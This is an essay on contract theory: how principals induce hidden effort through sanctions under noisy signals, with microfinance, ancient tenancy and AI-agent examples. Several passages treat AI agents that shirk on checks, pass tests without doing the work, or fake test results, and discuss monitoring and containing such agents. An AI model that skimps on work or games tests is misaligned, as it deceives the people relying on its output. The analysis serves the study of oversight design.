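# Incentives under noisy monitoring: sanctions, hidden effort and the option to leave

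## Hidden effort, a noisy signal and an input that can be withheld

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to do work but cannot see how hard the agent works. The agent may be a person, a firm or an AI system. Often the principal sees only an outcome that depends partly on luck. If the principal controls something the agent needs for the work, such as credit, equipment or computing power, it can threaten to withhold that input after a bad outcome. Economists have studied such arrangements formally since around 1970, in the field now called contract theory, and researchers have recently begun to apply the theory to AI agents.

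For example, the Malawi Rural Finance Corporation, a state-owned microfinance lender, financed seed, fertilizer and chemicals for smallholders who wanted to grow paprika for the 2008 harvest. The average loan was about $117. Once farmers had the fertilizer, they could spread it on the paprika or divert it to another crop, and they could weed often or seldom. The lender saw little of this, but it did see the money from the harvest, because the company that bought the paprika passed the proceeds on. A poor harvest could be the result of diverted fertilizer or bad weather.

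The lender tried to deter default by refusing new credit to defaulters, and few farmers had another formal lender to turn to. But a defaulter could apply again under a different name, and the loan officers who might have recognized the face had typically spent only two years at the branch. *Credit Market Consequences of Improved Personal Identification* (Giné, Goldberg and Yang, 2012) describes an experiment on this problem. Every farmers' club heard the same talk about defaulters losing access to credit, and the researchers took fingerprints from the members of randomly chosen clubs. Among the fifth of borrowers with the highest predicted risk of default, the average share of the loan repaid was 92.2% with fingerprints and 66.7% without. The fingerprinted farmers in this high-risk group also diverted fewer inputs away from the paprika. Fingerprinting made no difference to repayment among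 low-risk borrowers. The announced penalty was the same in both groups, but fingerprinting made the lender better able to carry it out.

Suppose a firm gives an AI agent a programming task, a computing budget and access to the firm's tools, and checks only whether the finished code passes a set of tests. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, point out that people who delegate coding to fleets of agents do not intend to review the result line by line. Effort here is mostly computation. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gives examples such as verifying a claim, inspecting a plan and flagging a risk, which all use time, computing power and tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes). An agent may pass the tests without taking these steps, or take them and fail because a test is faulty. After a failure, the firm can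 cut the agent's budget or take away its tools.

An AI agent is much less certain than a farmer to respond to that threat. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen note that an AI agent's response to incentives depends on its training. Their case for treating such agents as profit-seekers rests partly on treating the agent and the company that sells it as a single party, since the company does respond to money.

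### The model

Both cases fit one small model. The agent either works or shirks. The principal then sees a good or a bad signal and may withhold the input after a bad one.

| Symbol | Meaning | Lender and farmer | Firm and AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | effort cost: what the agent gives up by working | hours of weeding, and whatever the fertilizer would have earned elsewhere | computation spent on checking |
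| p | chance of a good signal if the agent works | good harvest after careful farming | tests pass after careful work |
| q | chance of a good signal if the agent shirks | good harvest anyway | tests pass anyway |
| B | sanction: what the agent loses when the principal withholds the input | value of the next loan | value of the budget and tools |
| u | outside option: what the agent gets if it leaves | income from other crops or lenders | income from other customers, if the agent is a firm |

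Effort makes a good signal more likely, so p is larger than q. The difference p − q is the signal gap. The likelihood ratio of a bad signal, L = (1 − q)/(1 − p), is how many times as likely a bad signal is under shirking as under work.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a gold miner who finds $2,000 of gold with probability 2/3 when working hard and 1/3 when shirking, and $500 otherwise. Hard work therefore adds $500 to the average find and costs the miner only 10, but a miner on a fixed wage shirks because the extra gold goes to the employer. This is moral hazard, in which an agent whose effort nobody can see may choose less of it than the principal wants. In the notation above, p = 2/3, q = 1/3, the signal gap is 1/3 and L is 2. A poor find is twice as likely from a shirker, but one hard-working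 miner in three also has one. If the employer punishes every poor find, that third suffers a false sanction, meaning a sanction on an agent who did work.

The order of moves follows the standard model, as the economist Bengt Holmström sets it out in his Nobel lecture (Holmström (2016), *Pay For Performance and Beyond*), with a withheld input in place of performance pay:

1. The principal offers the input and announces what it will do after a good and after a bad signal.
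2. The agent accepts, or leaves and gets u.
3. The agent works or shirks, unseen.
4. Luck plays its part, and both sides see the signal.
5. After a bad signal the principal either withholds the input, which costs the agent B, or relents.

At step 2 the agent has no credible promise to offer, because nobody could tell afterwards whether it had worked. The standard model assumes that the principal, by contrast, has commitment, which is the ability to carry out an announced sanction even when doing so is no longer in its interest.

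That assumption is stronger than it looks. Suppose the threat succeeds and the agent works. The principal understands the agent's incentives, so it knows that any bad signal is due to bad luck. Holmström remarks on this oddity: the best contract looks as if the principal were inferring effort from the outcome, although there is nothing left to infer. This matters little where a court enforces the contract. Where the principal itself decides at step 5, it has to punish an agent it believes innocent, and may lose a productive partner by doing so. In a footnote to his original paper on the subject, Holmström (1979), *Moral hazard and observability*, he suggested that one reason firms still keep unwritten promises to their employees is concern for their reputation in the labor market.

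### Why the contract cannot simply require effort

A lender that could write "weed three times and put all the fertilizer on the paprika" into the loan and enforce it would not need threats about the harvest. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper to the Nobel prize that Holmström shared with Oliver Hart, lists three obstacles. The principal may not see the agent's action. Even if the principal sees it, describing the right action in advance may be difficult. And even if the principal can do both, a court may be unable to verify what the agent did.

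The same obstacles apply to AI agents, but their relative importance differs. A firm can log every command an agent runs, so in one sense it can observe the agent's effort, but reading the logs takes up time that the firm hoped to save by delegating. Rauba and colleagues add that an agent's explanation of a decision is often written after the fact and need not match the computation behind it. Describing careful work in advance may be even harder, since nobody could enforce a clause such as "check the edge cases".

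Hidden effort does harm only under certain conditions. It does none if p = 1, because an agent that works then never produces a bad signal. A bad signal therefore proves shirking, and a severe enough threat secures effort without ever punishing an agent that worked. Hidden effort also does no harm if the principal can sell the whole job to the agent. A farmer who pays a fixed fee and keeps the entire harvest has every reason to look after it. But the agent must be able to afford the fee and willing to bear the risk, and someone who has to borrow $117 for seed and fertilizer is unlikely to be either.

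### Which signals are worth using

Holmström shows that the best contract departs from a flat wage according to 1 minus a likelihood ratio, which is the outcome's probability under shirking divided by its probability under work. Stronger evidence of either shirking or work therefore moves pay further from the flat wage. After a bad signal the ratio is L, which is 2 in the gold mine example, so the formula gives 1 − 2 = −1 and the miner earns less than the flat wage. After a good signal the ratio is q/p = 1/2, so the formula gives +1/2 and the miner earns a bonus.

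By the same reasoning, a signal is worth using if and only if it adds information about the agent's effort beyond what the signals already in use provide. Holmström proved this result, called the informativeness principle, in 1979.

Even a very noisy measure of effort is worth using, because the principal can give it so small a weight that the added risk is negligible next to the gain in incentives. A signal can also be useful without concerning the agent directly. If a natural disaster destroys the crop, the lender learns nothing about effort from the harvest and should not hold the farmer responsible. A rain gauge is therefore valuable to the lender even though no farmer controls the rain. Conversely, a signal closely tied to the bad outcome can be worthless. If locking the door prevents burglaries but has no effect on how much a burglar takes, an insurer learns something about the locking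 from the burglary itself but nothing more from the size of the loss. The principal can also save money by collecting the extra signal only after a bad outcome, as when a lender visits only the fields that failed.

The principle that any informative signal helps, however noisy, does not necessarily carry over from pay to withheld inputs. It assumes that the extra signal costs nothing to collect and use, and it does not measure the signal's value. Holmström also notes that it can fail when the principal has to choose from a restricted set of contracts, such as ones that change pay in steps. Withholding an input is usually a step of this kind. A lender cannot give a weak signal a tiny weight if its smallest sanction is refusing the whole loan. It can soften the sanction by lending less, or by refusing only some of the time, but not every input allows that.

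The principle also cannot settle whether a firm should go by test results or by user complaints, because it only compares a set of signals with the same set plus something extra. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (Xia, 2026) covers the general case. Roughly, one measure is at least as cheap as another in every such problem if the principal can use it to reproduce any pattern of rewards that the other measure allows with bounded, non-negative payments. Xia's model separates the outcome the principal cares about from the measure it can contract on. For the paprika lender the two nearly coincide, because the harvest money repays the loan. They differ for the firm with the AI agent, which wants software that works but sees a test report.

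### Hidden type and containment

So far every agent has had the same c, p and q, and the principal has known them. In practice, a bad signal may also come from an agent that would have done badly however hard it tried. Economists call it hidden type, or adverse selection, when the agent knows something about itself before the deal that the principal does not. Better screening of applicants helps with this problem, but a threat meant to induce effort does little for a farmer with poor soil or a model that lacks the ability to solve the task.

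Hidden type and hidden effort are hard to tell apart in data, because harsher terms change both who signs up and how they behave afterwards. *Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2009) separates them using an experiment with a South African lender that typically charged 200% a year. The lender mailed offers at randomly chosen interest rates to about 58,000 former clients, then surprised a random subset of those who accepted with a lower rate. People who accepted at the same rate had selected themselves in the same way, so if their final rates differed, any gap in their repayment came from behavior. People with the same final rate faced identical incentives, so a gap between those who had accepted at different rates came from hidden type, which includes how much effort they already expected to make. A further random group learned that they would keep the low rate on later loans if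 they stayed in good standing, which was in effect a threat to withhold cheap credit.

The evidence was strong for moral hazard and weaker for hidden type. Moral hazard accounted for roughly 13% to 21% of default. But the borrowers were former clients with good repayment records, and a lender probably knows less about a stranger's type. In Malawi, the farmers learned about the fingerprinting before they decided how much to borrow, and those who gave fingerprints chose smaller loans. Giné and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the better repayment came from changed effort, although the farmers' use of fertilizer on the paprika rather than elsewhere suggests that some of it did.

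A principal may also restrict an input as containment, for reasons unrelated to effort. For example, a firm may remove an AI agent's access to a customer database because the agent might delete it. The removal itself prevents the deletion, whereas an incentive has to change what the agent does beforehand, so it requires an agent that can foresee the sanction and would rather avoid it. Rauba and colleagues make a similar distinction between rules that limit which outcomes are possible and rules that attach rewards or penalties to outcomes.

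The usage limits that AI providers set are mostly containment. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen mention a student who accidentally used up a whole course's token budget, and a cap prevents that whether or not anyone changes their behavior in response. It does nothing to improve the work, and users complain of tokens wasted on answers that the limit cut short. The Malawian lender used both containment and incentives. It gave the loan as credit at a farm supply shop instead of cash, which limited what borrowers could do with it, and it withheld the next loan from those who defaulted. A single act can serve both purposes, which makes it easy to misread. When a firm cuts off an agent after a failed job, it is safer from that agent's next failure even if the threat of being cut off had no effect on how the agent worked.

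When hidden effort is the only problem, the open questions concern B. An agent that shirks saves c for certain and raises its risk of the sanction only by the signal gap, so the first question is how large B must be to outweigh the saving. Whatever its size, the sanction hits a working agent with probability 1 − p, and a field may then go unplanted or a capable system sit idle. How much that wastes depends on how much the input adds to the agent's effort, and docking pay might waste less. The agent must also believe that the principal will carry out the sanction, and in Malawi making the threat believable required a fingerprint reader. The threat mattered to those farmers partly because so few of them had another lender. An agent with a good outside option can leave to avoid the sanction, and a principal who has a replacement available has less reason not to impose it.

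## How large a sanction must be when the signal errs

An agent that works bears the effort cost c and still loses B with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is c + (1 − p)B. An agent that shirks saves the effort but loses B with probability 1 − q, for an expected loss of (1 − q)B. Working is at least as good as shirking if

(p − q)·B ≥ c.

An agent has reason to take care only if the sanction for failure, B, times the amount by which care raises the probability of success is at least the cost of care. Suppose careful work succeeds with probability p = 0.8, careless work succeeds with probability q = 0.5, and care costs c = 3. The difference in probability is 0.3, so B must be at least 10, more than three times the cost of care. One in five careful agents still fails and loses the 10.

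p and q affect B only through their difference. On a harder task with p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the gap is still 0.3 and B is still 10. But 60% of working agents are now sanctioned, and the average loss from false sanctions rises from 2 to 6. With B at its minimum, this average loss is (1 − p)·c/(p − q), which simplifies to c/(L − 1), where L is the likelihood ratio of a bad signal. L is 2.5 on the easier task and 1.5 on the harder one, so working agents lose more on the harder task even though B is the same. An agent deciding whether to take the job will weigh that average loss as well as the effort.

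The same minimum appears in contracts that use money. Jeong, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics*, study a principal who hires an agent to control a noisy system, such as the frequency of a power grid, and pays one of two amounts depending on how the system behaved. With the numbers above and no discounting, their formulas give a fine of 5 after a bad signal and a reward of 5 after a good one, measured in the agent's utility. If the principal may not fine the agent, the payments become 0 and 10, so the difference between them is still 10.

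### A checker that makes mistakes

The tests that a firm runs on an AI agent's code can be wrong. Suppose they pass 90% of good outcomes and 20% of bad ones. A working agent then passes with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and a shirking agent with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. In general, imperfect tests multiply the signal gap by the difference between their pass rates for good and bad outcomes. Here the gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.21, so B must be at least 3/0.21, or about 14.3. A working agent's chance of being sanctioned also rises from 20% to 24%.

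The difference in pass rates determines how large B must be, but not who bears it. The checkers in the last three rows below all multiply the gap by 0.7, so they need the same sanction.

| Checker | Sanction needed | Share of working agents sanctioned | Average loss of a working agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 10 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Passes all good outcomes and 30% of bad ones | 14.3 | 14% | 2.0 |
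| Passes 90% of good outcomes and 20% of bad ones | 14.3 | 24% | 3.4 |
| Passes 70% of good outcomes and no bad ones | 14.3 | 44% | 6.3 |

A checker that misses some faults but raises no false alarms lowers the rates at which workers and shirkers fail the check by the same proportion, so L stays at 2.5. The sanction must be larger, but it falls on correspondingly fewer people. False alarms add failures unrelated to effort, which lowers L. For incentives alone, a principal that can make the sanction large enough should therefore prefer tests that pass some bad code to tests that reject some good code, though the bad code that passes may do damage.

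*Indicator Choice in Pay-for-Performance* (Mahzoon, Shourideh and Zetlin-Jones, 2023) derives the same error factor for a reward, then considers an agent who can choose the checker. A noisier checker requires a larger reward, which the agent collects. If effort is a small enough burden relative to the value it adds, the agent can choose just enough noise to take the whole gain from its effort, leaving the principal no better off than if the agent had shirked. This is a reason not to let a supplier write its own acceptance tests. The argument applies only to rewards, because under a sanction a noisier checker means larger losses for the agent and no larger prize.

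### Effort by degrees and a pass mark

Most agents can choose how hard to work, and not only whether to. Suppose that output equals effort plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and that the principal withholds the input if output falls below a pass mark. A little more effort shifts the whole bell curve of possible outputs upward. The chance of failing drops by the height of the curve at the mark, times the extra effort. That height is greatest when the mark equals expected output, where it is 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ. One more unit of effort then saves the agent about

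B/(σ√(2π))

in expected sanctions, and the agent adds effort until the next unit costs more than this. If the noise doubles, the incentive halves and the principal has to double B to restore it. A mark at expected output is also a harsh one, since half of all agents who work as hard as the principal wants will miss it.

The same reasoning applies when the noise is in the standard rather than the output. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, consider parties such as a railroad whose sparks may set fire to neighboring fields. The law demands reasonable care, but the railroad must decide how much to spend on spark arresters before it learns what a court considers reasonable. A traditional recommendation was to set the fine at the harm divided by the probability of punishment, so that an offender with a one-in-four chance of being caught pays four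 times the harm. Calfee and Craswell show that a fixed fine should instead equal the harm from a little less care divided by the resulting increase in the probability of punishment. The two rules agree only when the offender has two options, such as to murder or not to murder. An uncertain standard can lead to too little care, because the railroad may escape liability, or to too much, because every extra precaution reduces its chance of paying. These effects need not cancel out, even if the standard is set at the ideal level and errors are equally likely in both directions.

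A numerical example shows where the formula for the marginal incentive fails. Suppose effort e costs 0.03e² and the principal wants an effort of 10, which costs 3 in total. A further unit would cost about 0.6. With σ = 5 and the mark at 10, the formula gives B = 0.6 × 5 × √(2π), or about 7.5, and the agent does choose 10.

With σ = 2, the formula gives a sanction of only 3. An agent that works at 10 spends 3 on effort and fails half the time, for an expected loss of 4.5. An agent that does nothing fails almost every time and loses about 3, so it is better off, even though a small cut in effort from 10 would not reduce the expected loss. In this example, the formula's sanction is too small whenever σ is below about 4. The problem gets worse as the signal improves, because the sanction approaches zero with σ while working at 10 still means spending 3 on effort.

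The formula compares the chosen effort only with efforts close to it, a shortcut economists call the first-order approach. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, gives two conditions that together make it valid. Better outcomes must always be stronger evidence of effort, and each further unit of effort must reduce the chance of falling below any mark by less than the previous unit did. Normal noise violates the second condition, because for an agent far below the mark, the first units of effort barely change the chance of reaching it and later units help more. A principal with an accurate signal therefore has to check separately that the agent would not rather give up. If the signal is almost exact and the mark is set at the desired effort, B has to exceed the whole cost of reaching the mark.

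### How noise can raise effort

If the sanction and the pass mark are both fixed at 10 and the effort cost is unchanged, the agent's best effort first rises and then falls as the noise increases.

| Spread of the noise (σ) | Effort the agent chooses | Chance of the sanction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0% |
| 1 | 11.9 | 3% |
| 2 | 12.8 | 8% |
| 5 | 12.1 | 33% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 65% |
| 20 | 3.1 | 63% |

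Without noise, the agent does exactly enough to pass. With a little noise, it adds a safety margin, because an error could turn a narrow pass into a fail. With a lot of noise, the result depends mostly on luck, so effort gains the agent little.

Cowen and Glazer (1996), in *More monitoring can induce less effort*, made this argument about fixed prizes, such as a promotion or a passing grade. A student facing a single exam question has to master all the material to be sure of passing. If the exam has many questions and the pass mark is 70%, mastering 70% of the material is enough. In their model, an agent carries out many activities, the principal receives accurate reports about a random few of them, and the agent wins the prize if the share of reports that mention shirking is low enough. In one of their examples, the agent shirks more when the average number of reports rises from three to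 four.

Whether better information reduces effort depends on how much effort the agent made before. If the agent was doing more than the standard requires, perfect information always makes it do less. If it was doing less, it may now meet the standard, as the agent in the table does when σ falls from 10 to 0, or it may give up. For example, if the sanction is cut to 2.5, which is less than the cost of 3 to meet the standard, the agent makes an effort of about 1 when σ is 10 but none when the signal is perfect.

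This does not refute the informativeness principle, which can fail for contracts that change pay in steps, as a pass mark does. The result in the table also depends on a fixed mark. A principal with a perfect signal could raise the mark to 18, and the agent would still meet it, at an effort cost of 9.7. Noise could add almost nothing to the agent's effort, because no agent spends more than 10 to avoid losing 10. Cowen and Glazer find that a principal who sets the mark freely may still prefer less information, but their principal pays for the prize, and under perfect information every agent who meets the standard collects it. In practice, if a test suite has a pass mark that nobody can easily change, making the tests more exact may lead a capable agent to do less.

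Cowen and Glazer suggest that firms could keep some useful ignorance by rotating managers, since a new boss does not yet know who is talented and everyone has to prove themselves again. Without rotation, a worker who knows that the manager has already heard several good reports about them can relax.

### Why sanctions should follow the likelihood ratio

So far, a bad outcome has been a single event. When several outcomes are possible, the principal also has to decide which to sanction, and the worst outcome is not necessarily the right choice.

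In an example of Stole's, output can be low, middling or high. These results have probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 if the agent works, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 if the agent shirks. Shirking therefore makes low output only 1.25 times as likely, but middling output four times as likely. Perhaps some accident ruins the output however hard the agent works, while neglect typically makes it middling. If effort again costs 3, the options compare as follows.

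| Sanction after | Sanction needed | Share of working agents sanctioned | Average loss of a working agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low output only | 30 | 40% | 12 |
| Middling output only | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Low or middling output | 7.5 | 50% | 3.75 |

Punishing only the worst result requires the largest sanction and does the most harm to agents that worked. Punishing only the middling result keeps the average loss lowest, in line with the formula c/(L − 1).

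A practical objection to a rule like this is that an agent that sees a mediocre result coming could spoil it, turning a punishable outcome into an excusable one. Stole notes that if agents can freely destroy output, the principal may have to use a contract under which better results never make the agent worse off. If the likelihood ratio falls steadily as outcomes improve, an ordinary pass mark sorts the outcomes correctly and the problem does not arise.

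*Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) argues that this is likely when a client buys a trained machine-learning model. In its main example, a hospital pays a supplier for a model that decides which patients to admit. The supplier can save money by labeling only part of the training data. If the finished model is right in 74% of test cases, the hospital cannot tell whether the supplier skimped or collected good data and was unlucky. But the more accurate the model is, the more likely it is that the supplier used plenty of data.

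When the supplier can only work or shirk, Saig and colleagues find that the contract with the smallest maximum payment is all or nothing. The client pays the full amount after every outcome that is more likely if the supplier works than if it shirks, and nothing otherwise. The full amount is the effort cost divided by the largest signal gap that any division of the outcomes into two groups can produce. In Stole's example that gap is 0.4, from grouping low and middling output together, which gives the 7.5 in the table. Saig and colleagues prove this rule by showing that the problem is equivalent to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the statistical result that the best test between two hypotheses compares their likelihoods. Jeong and colleagues reach a similar rule for a series of continuous measurements.

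The table also shows that a principal cannot both minimize the sanction and spare as many working agents as possible. The smallest workable sanction requires punishing both low and middling output. Punishing only middling output spares more working agents but requires a sanction of 10. If the input is worth only 8 to the agent, losing it is too small a sanction for that policy, so the principal must punish both levels of output, and half of the working agents will lose the input instead of a tenth.

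### Very large, very rare penalties

The economist James Mirrlees showed in 1974 that if noise is normally distributed and penalties are unlimited, the principal can punish only the most incriminating outcomes and still get as close as it likes to the result it would achieve if it could see effort directly. Stole's notes sketch the proof. The principal pays a flat wage unless the outcome falls below an extremely low mark, in which case it imposes a penalty just large enough to keep the agent working.

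In the example with σ = 5 and a desired effort of 10, each row has a lower pass mark than the one before and a larger sanction to compensate.

| Pass mark below expected output by | Sanction needed | Share of working agents sanctioned | Average loss of a working agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 50% | 3.8 |
| 1σ | 12.4 | 16% | 2.0 |
| 2σ | 56 | 2.3% | 1.3 |
| 3σ | 677 | 0.13% | 0.9 |
| 5σ | 2 million | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.6 |

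The average loss approaches zero because an extreme failure is very strong evidence that the agent did not work. With the threshold for failure three standard deviations below the expected output, an agent that did nothing would be more than 100 times as likely to fail as one that worked. The argument holds whether or not the agent is indifferent to risk, because the table measures the sanction by how much the agent minds it. But most of the reduction in average loss comes at less extreme thresholds. Moving the threshold from two to five standard deviations multiplies the sanction by about 36,000 and reduces a working agent's average loss by 0.7.

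Since the principal can always do slightly better with a still larger and rarer penalty, no contract is the best one. Holmström avoided this problem in his 1979 paper by putting bounds on pay, which he considered realistic because an agent cannot lose more than it owns. Mirrlees's result also depends on the shape of the bell curve. If freak accidents are common, a disaster may be no better evidence of shirking than a moderately bad result, and lowering the mark that triggers the penalty will not help.

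A principal whose only sanction is to withhold an input reaches a limit much sooner. It can't cut the input below zero, so B can't exceed what the input is worth to the agent, and B is smaller if the agent can get a substitute. Suppose the agent in the example above values its computing budget at 20. The principal can then lower the pass mark to about 1.4σ below expected output. About 8% of working agents still lose their budget, an average loss of 1.6 per working agent. If the budget is worth less than 7.5, no pass mark will produce an effort of 10.

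The limit also changes which evidence is worth having. Suppose an audit finds faked test results in 1% of cases where the agent shirked and mistakenly reports them in 0.01% of cases where it worked. L is 100, so if effort costs 3, false sanctions would cost a working agent only 0.03 on average. But because the signal gap is only 0.0099, the sanction would have to be about 303. With a limit of 20, the audit cannot produce effort by itself, while the crude signal with p = 0.8 and q = 0.5 can. Xia ranks performance measures differently when payments have an upper limit. A measure that is cheaper than another in every problem without a limit may lose that advantage when there is one.

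A principal that cannot impose a larger sanction can instead collect more signals. Suppose it gets ten independent signals about a single choice of effort, each good with probability 0.8 if the agent worked and 0.5 if it shirked. If it withholds the input after six or fewer good signals, it needs a sanction of 4.2 and punishes 12% of working agents. If it withholds the input only after four or fewer, it needs a sanction of 8.1 and punishes 0.6%. With one signal, it needed a sanction of 10 and punished 20%, so the extra signals allow both a smaller sanction and fewer mistakes. A cutoff of two or fewer good signals would require a sanction of 55, which is again more than withholding most inputs could impose.

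Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Monitoring with Rich Data*, prove a general version of this for pay. As the number of signals grows, a simple pass-or-fail contract approaches the ideal outcome at the same exponential rate as the best contract, while pay that rises in proportion to measured performance approaches it much more slowly. The pass mark has to be as lenient as possible without removing the incentive to work, because with plentiful data the main source of waste is that some agents who worked still fail. Frick and colleagues cite a survey of firms with bonus schemes, in which the most common answer was that 75% to 100% of workers receive the bonus.

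Their result concerns the speed of improvement as data accumulates, so it does not identify the best contract for a small number of signals, although lenient pass-or-fail contracts do well with moderate amounts of data in a worked example. Improvement is also slower when pay has a strict lower limit, which is the case closest to an input that cannot fall below zero. The result extends to correlated signals, but the data as a whole must become more precise as it accumulates, and ten tests that share a faulty assumption may be little more precise than one.

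### Dismissing farmers on a signal about the weather

The principal may be able to learn about the agent's luck instead of its effort. *Geography, Transparency, and Institutions* (Mayshar, Moav and Neeman, 2017) models ancient farming this way and works out how accurate such information must be before a threat of dismissal is worth using. The principal is a state or absentee landlord, the agent is a tenant farmer, and the input is the land.

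The season is good with probability g. A plot gives a high yield if the farmer works and the season is good, and a low yield otherwise. After the farmer has chosen how hard to work, both the farmer and the landlord see a public signal about the season, such as the height of a river flood. The signal is correct with probability q̃, so it is worthless at q̃ = 0.5 and perfect at q̃ = 1. The landlord pays every farmer a basic wage that covers subsistence and the effort of farming, and may add a bonus b, in effect a share of the crop, after a high yield. The landlord may also dismiss a farmer whose yield was low although the signal indicated a good season. Dismissal costs the landlord an amount K in lost output and in finding and training a replacement.

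A farmer who works is wrongly dismissed if the season was bad and the signal was mistaken, with probability (1 − g)(1 − q̃). Shirking adds g·q̃ to that risk, because a shirker also loses the land when the season was good and the signal correctly showed it. If V is the value of holding the plot from next year on, and δ is the weight that the farmer gives to next year relative to this one, the farmer works if

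g·b + g·q̃·δV ≥ c.

The second term is the effort condition again, with g·q̃ as the signal gap and δV as the sanction. The bonus covers the part of the effort cost that the threat does not.

Mayshar and colleagues choose numbers to suit the ancient Near East, setting the average crop to 1 and the cost of effort to 0.1. Four seasons in five are good, so g = 0.8. Interest rates on grain of about one third give δ = 0.75, and replacing a farmer costs two average crops. Without the threat of dismissal, the bonus has to be c/g, or 0.125. With the threat it can be smaller, but the landlord sometimes dismisses a hard-working farmer by mistake. The threat starts to benefit the landlord when the signal is right about 84% of the time. At that accuracy, it saves roughly 0.065 of a crop per farmer each year in bonuses, while wrongly dismissing about 3% of hard-working farmers each year costs about 0.064.

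The threshold depends heavily on the cost of replacement. In the same equations, it falls to about 0.71 if a new farmer costs one crop and rises to about 0.92 if one costs four. Mayshar and colleagues assume that K is high enough to rule out dismissing everyone with a low yield, whatever the weather. That policy would widen the signal gap from 0.67 to 0.8, but it would punish 20% of farmers who worked. Conditioning dismissal on the weather signal raises L from 5 to 22 but lets some shirkers off.

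The threat of dismissal cannot entirely replace the bonus. The farmer's basic wage only covers the costs of living and working, so the plot is worth keeping only for the future bonuses, and each cut in the bonus weakens that threat. Even with a perfect signal, the landlord has to pay a bonus of about 0.037.

The farmer bears the whole cost of the landlord's errors. When the landlord starts threatening dismissal, the landlord's income hardly changes, but the farmer's expected yearly surplus (income above the costs of living and working) falls from 0.1 to about 0.035 of a crop. If the signal improves further, wrongful dismissals become rarer and total income recovers. The landlord takes all of that gain and slightly more, since the farmer's surplus drops to 0.03 under a perfect signal. Farmers in this model do best where the landlord knows too little to threaten them. Mayshar and colleagues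 interpret the farmers' security there as a form of land ownership.

The model has been applied to three regions. In Egypt, the Nile flooded large, uniform basins, and officials recorded its height at gauges called Nilometers from the third millennium BCE. Anyone who knew the flood level knew roughly what a field should yield. Land nominally belonged to the pharaoh, and the few private leases that survive ran for a single year. In northern Mesopotamia, farming depended on patchy rainfall over uneven ground, so an outsider could not easily tell bad luck from neglect, and many families owned the land they worked. In southern Mesopotamia, sharecroppers did the farming, and the local elites who controlled the irrigation canals knew the conditions well.

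The pattern fits, but three regions are a small sample, and the evidence on Egyptian tenancy is so thin that historians fill the gaps with practices from the Middle Ages to the 19th century. The regions also differed in more than the accuracy of the signal. Egyptian land was uniform, so a new farmer needed little knowledge of a particular plot. This made farmers easy to replace, which in the model favors dismissal by itself. Other scholars attribute the strength of the Egyptian state to the deserts on either side of the Nile, which left farmers with nowhere to go. Mayshar and colleagues accept that this fits Egypt, but argue that it does not adequately explain why northern and southern Mesopotamia developed so differently.

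## Withholding an input compared with withholding pay

A fine transfers money from the agent to the principal. In the earlier example, where care costs 3 and raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, a fine of 10 for failure costs an agent who takes care 2 on average. The principal receives that 2 and can offset it in advance with higher base pay. If the agent does not mind risk, fines on agents who took care therefore cause no combined loss to the two sides.

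When the principal leaves an input idle, nobody receives what the agent loses. Suppose that losing the input costs the agent 10 and costs the principal another 6, its share of the work that no longer gets done. Each false sanction then destroys 16, an average of 3.2 per working agent, which is more than the effort costs. If a success is worth V to the two sides together, care adds 0.3V. Inducing care with a fine is worthwhile if V is above 10, but inducing it by withholding an input is worthwhile only if V is above about 21, because the gain must also cover the losses from false sanctions.

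Fines have a limit too, since an agent cannot pay more than it owns. Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, gives the example of an executive whose effort costs 10 and raises the chance of a large profit from 0.5 to 0.9. To make the effort worthwhile, pay after a large profit must exceed pay after no profit by at least 10/0.4, or 25. An executive with savings might accept 17.5 after a large profit and a fine of 7.5 after no profit. After the cost of effort, that leaves 5 on average, as much as the executive could get elsewhere. An executive without savings cannot pay the fine, so the corporation has to offer 25 and 0, which leaves 12.5 on average. The executive therefore earns a rent of 7.5, the amount above what they could get elsewhere.

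A principal that threatens to withhold an input also has to leave the agent a rent. If it charges the agent the input's full value, the agent loses nothing when the input is withheld. The ancient landlord faced this problem because each cut in the farmer's bonus made the plot less worth keeping. A principal can also keep increasing a bonus, whereas an input is useful only up to a limit. For example, a farmer whose field needs two bags of fertilizer has no use for a third.

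### Working with less

Withholding half of a complementary input usually reduces what effort achieves, whereas docking last month's pay does not change what effort achieves this month. A farmer who gets half the fertilizer and spreads it over the whole field has as many weeds to pull as before, but pulling them saves a smaller crop. Suppose this reduces the signal gap from 0.3 to 0.15. Effort still costs 3, so the threat needed to make the farmer work doubles from 10 to 20.

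| | Full input | Half the fertilizer on the whole field | Half the fertilizer on half the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good harvest with care | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Chance of a good harvest without care | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effort cost | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Sanction needed | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Share of working farmers sanctioned | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| Average loss of a working farmer | 2 | 7 | 1 |

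If full credit is worth 16 to the farmer, a lender can secure effort when it supplies the full amount of fertilizer. Once it has cut the fertilizer by half, it can no longer secure effort, even by promising to restore full credit after a good harvest and end all credit after a bad one. The difference between those outcomes is worth 16 to the farmer, but effort now requires a difference of 20. The farmer therefore stops weeding while the lender still supplies half the fertilizer.

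The last column shows a way to avoid this. If the lender reduces the job along with the input, so that the farmer properly plants half the field, the job takes less effort and a smaller threat is enough. Similarly, a firm that halves an AI agent's computing budget could give it half as many tasks, instead of the same tasks with less computation for each.

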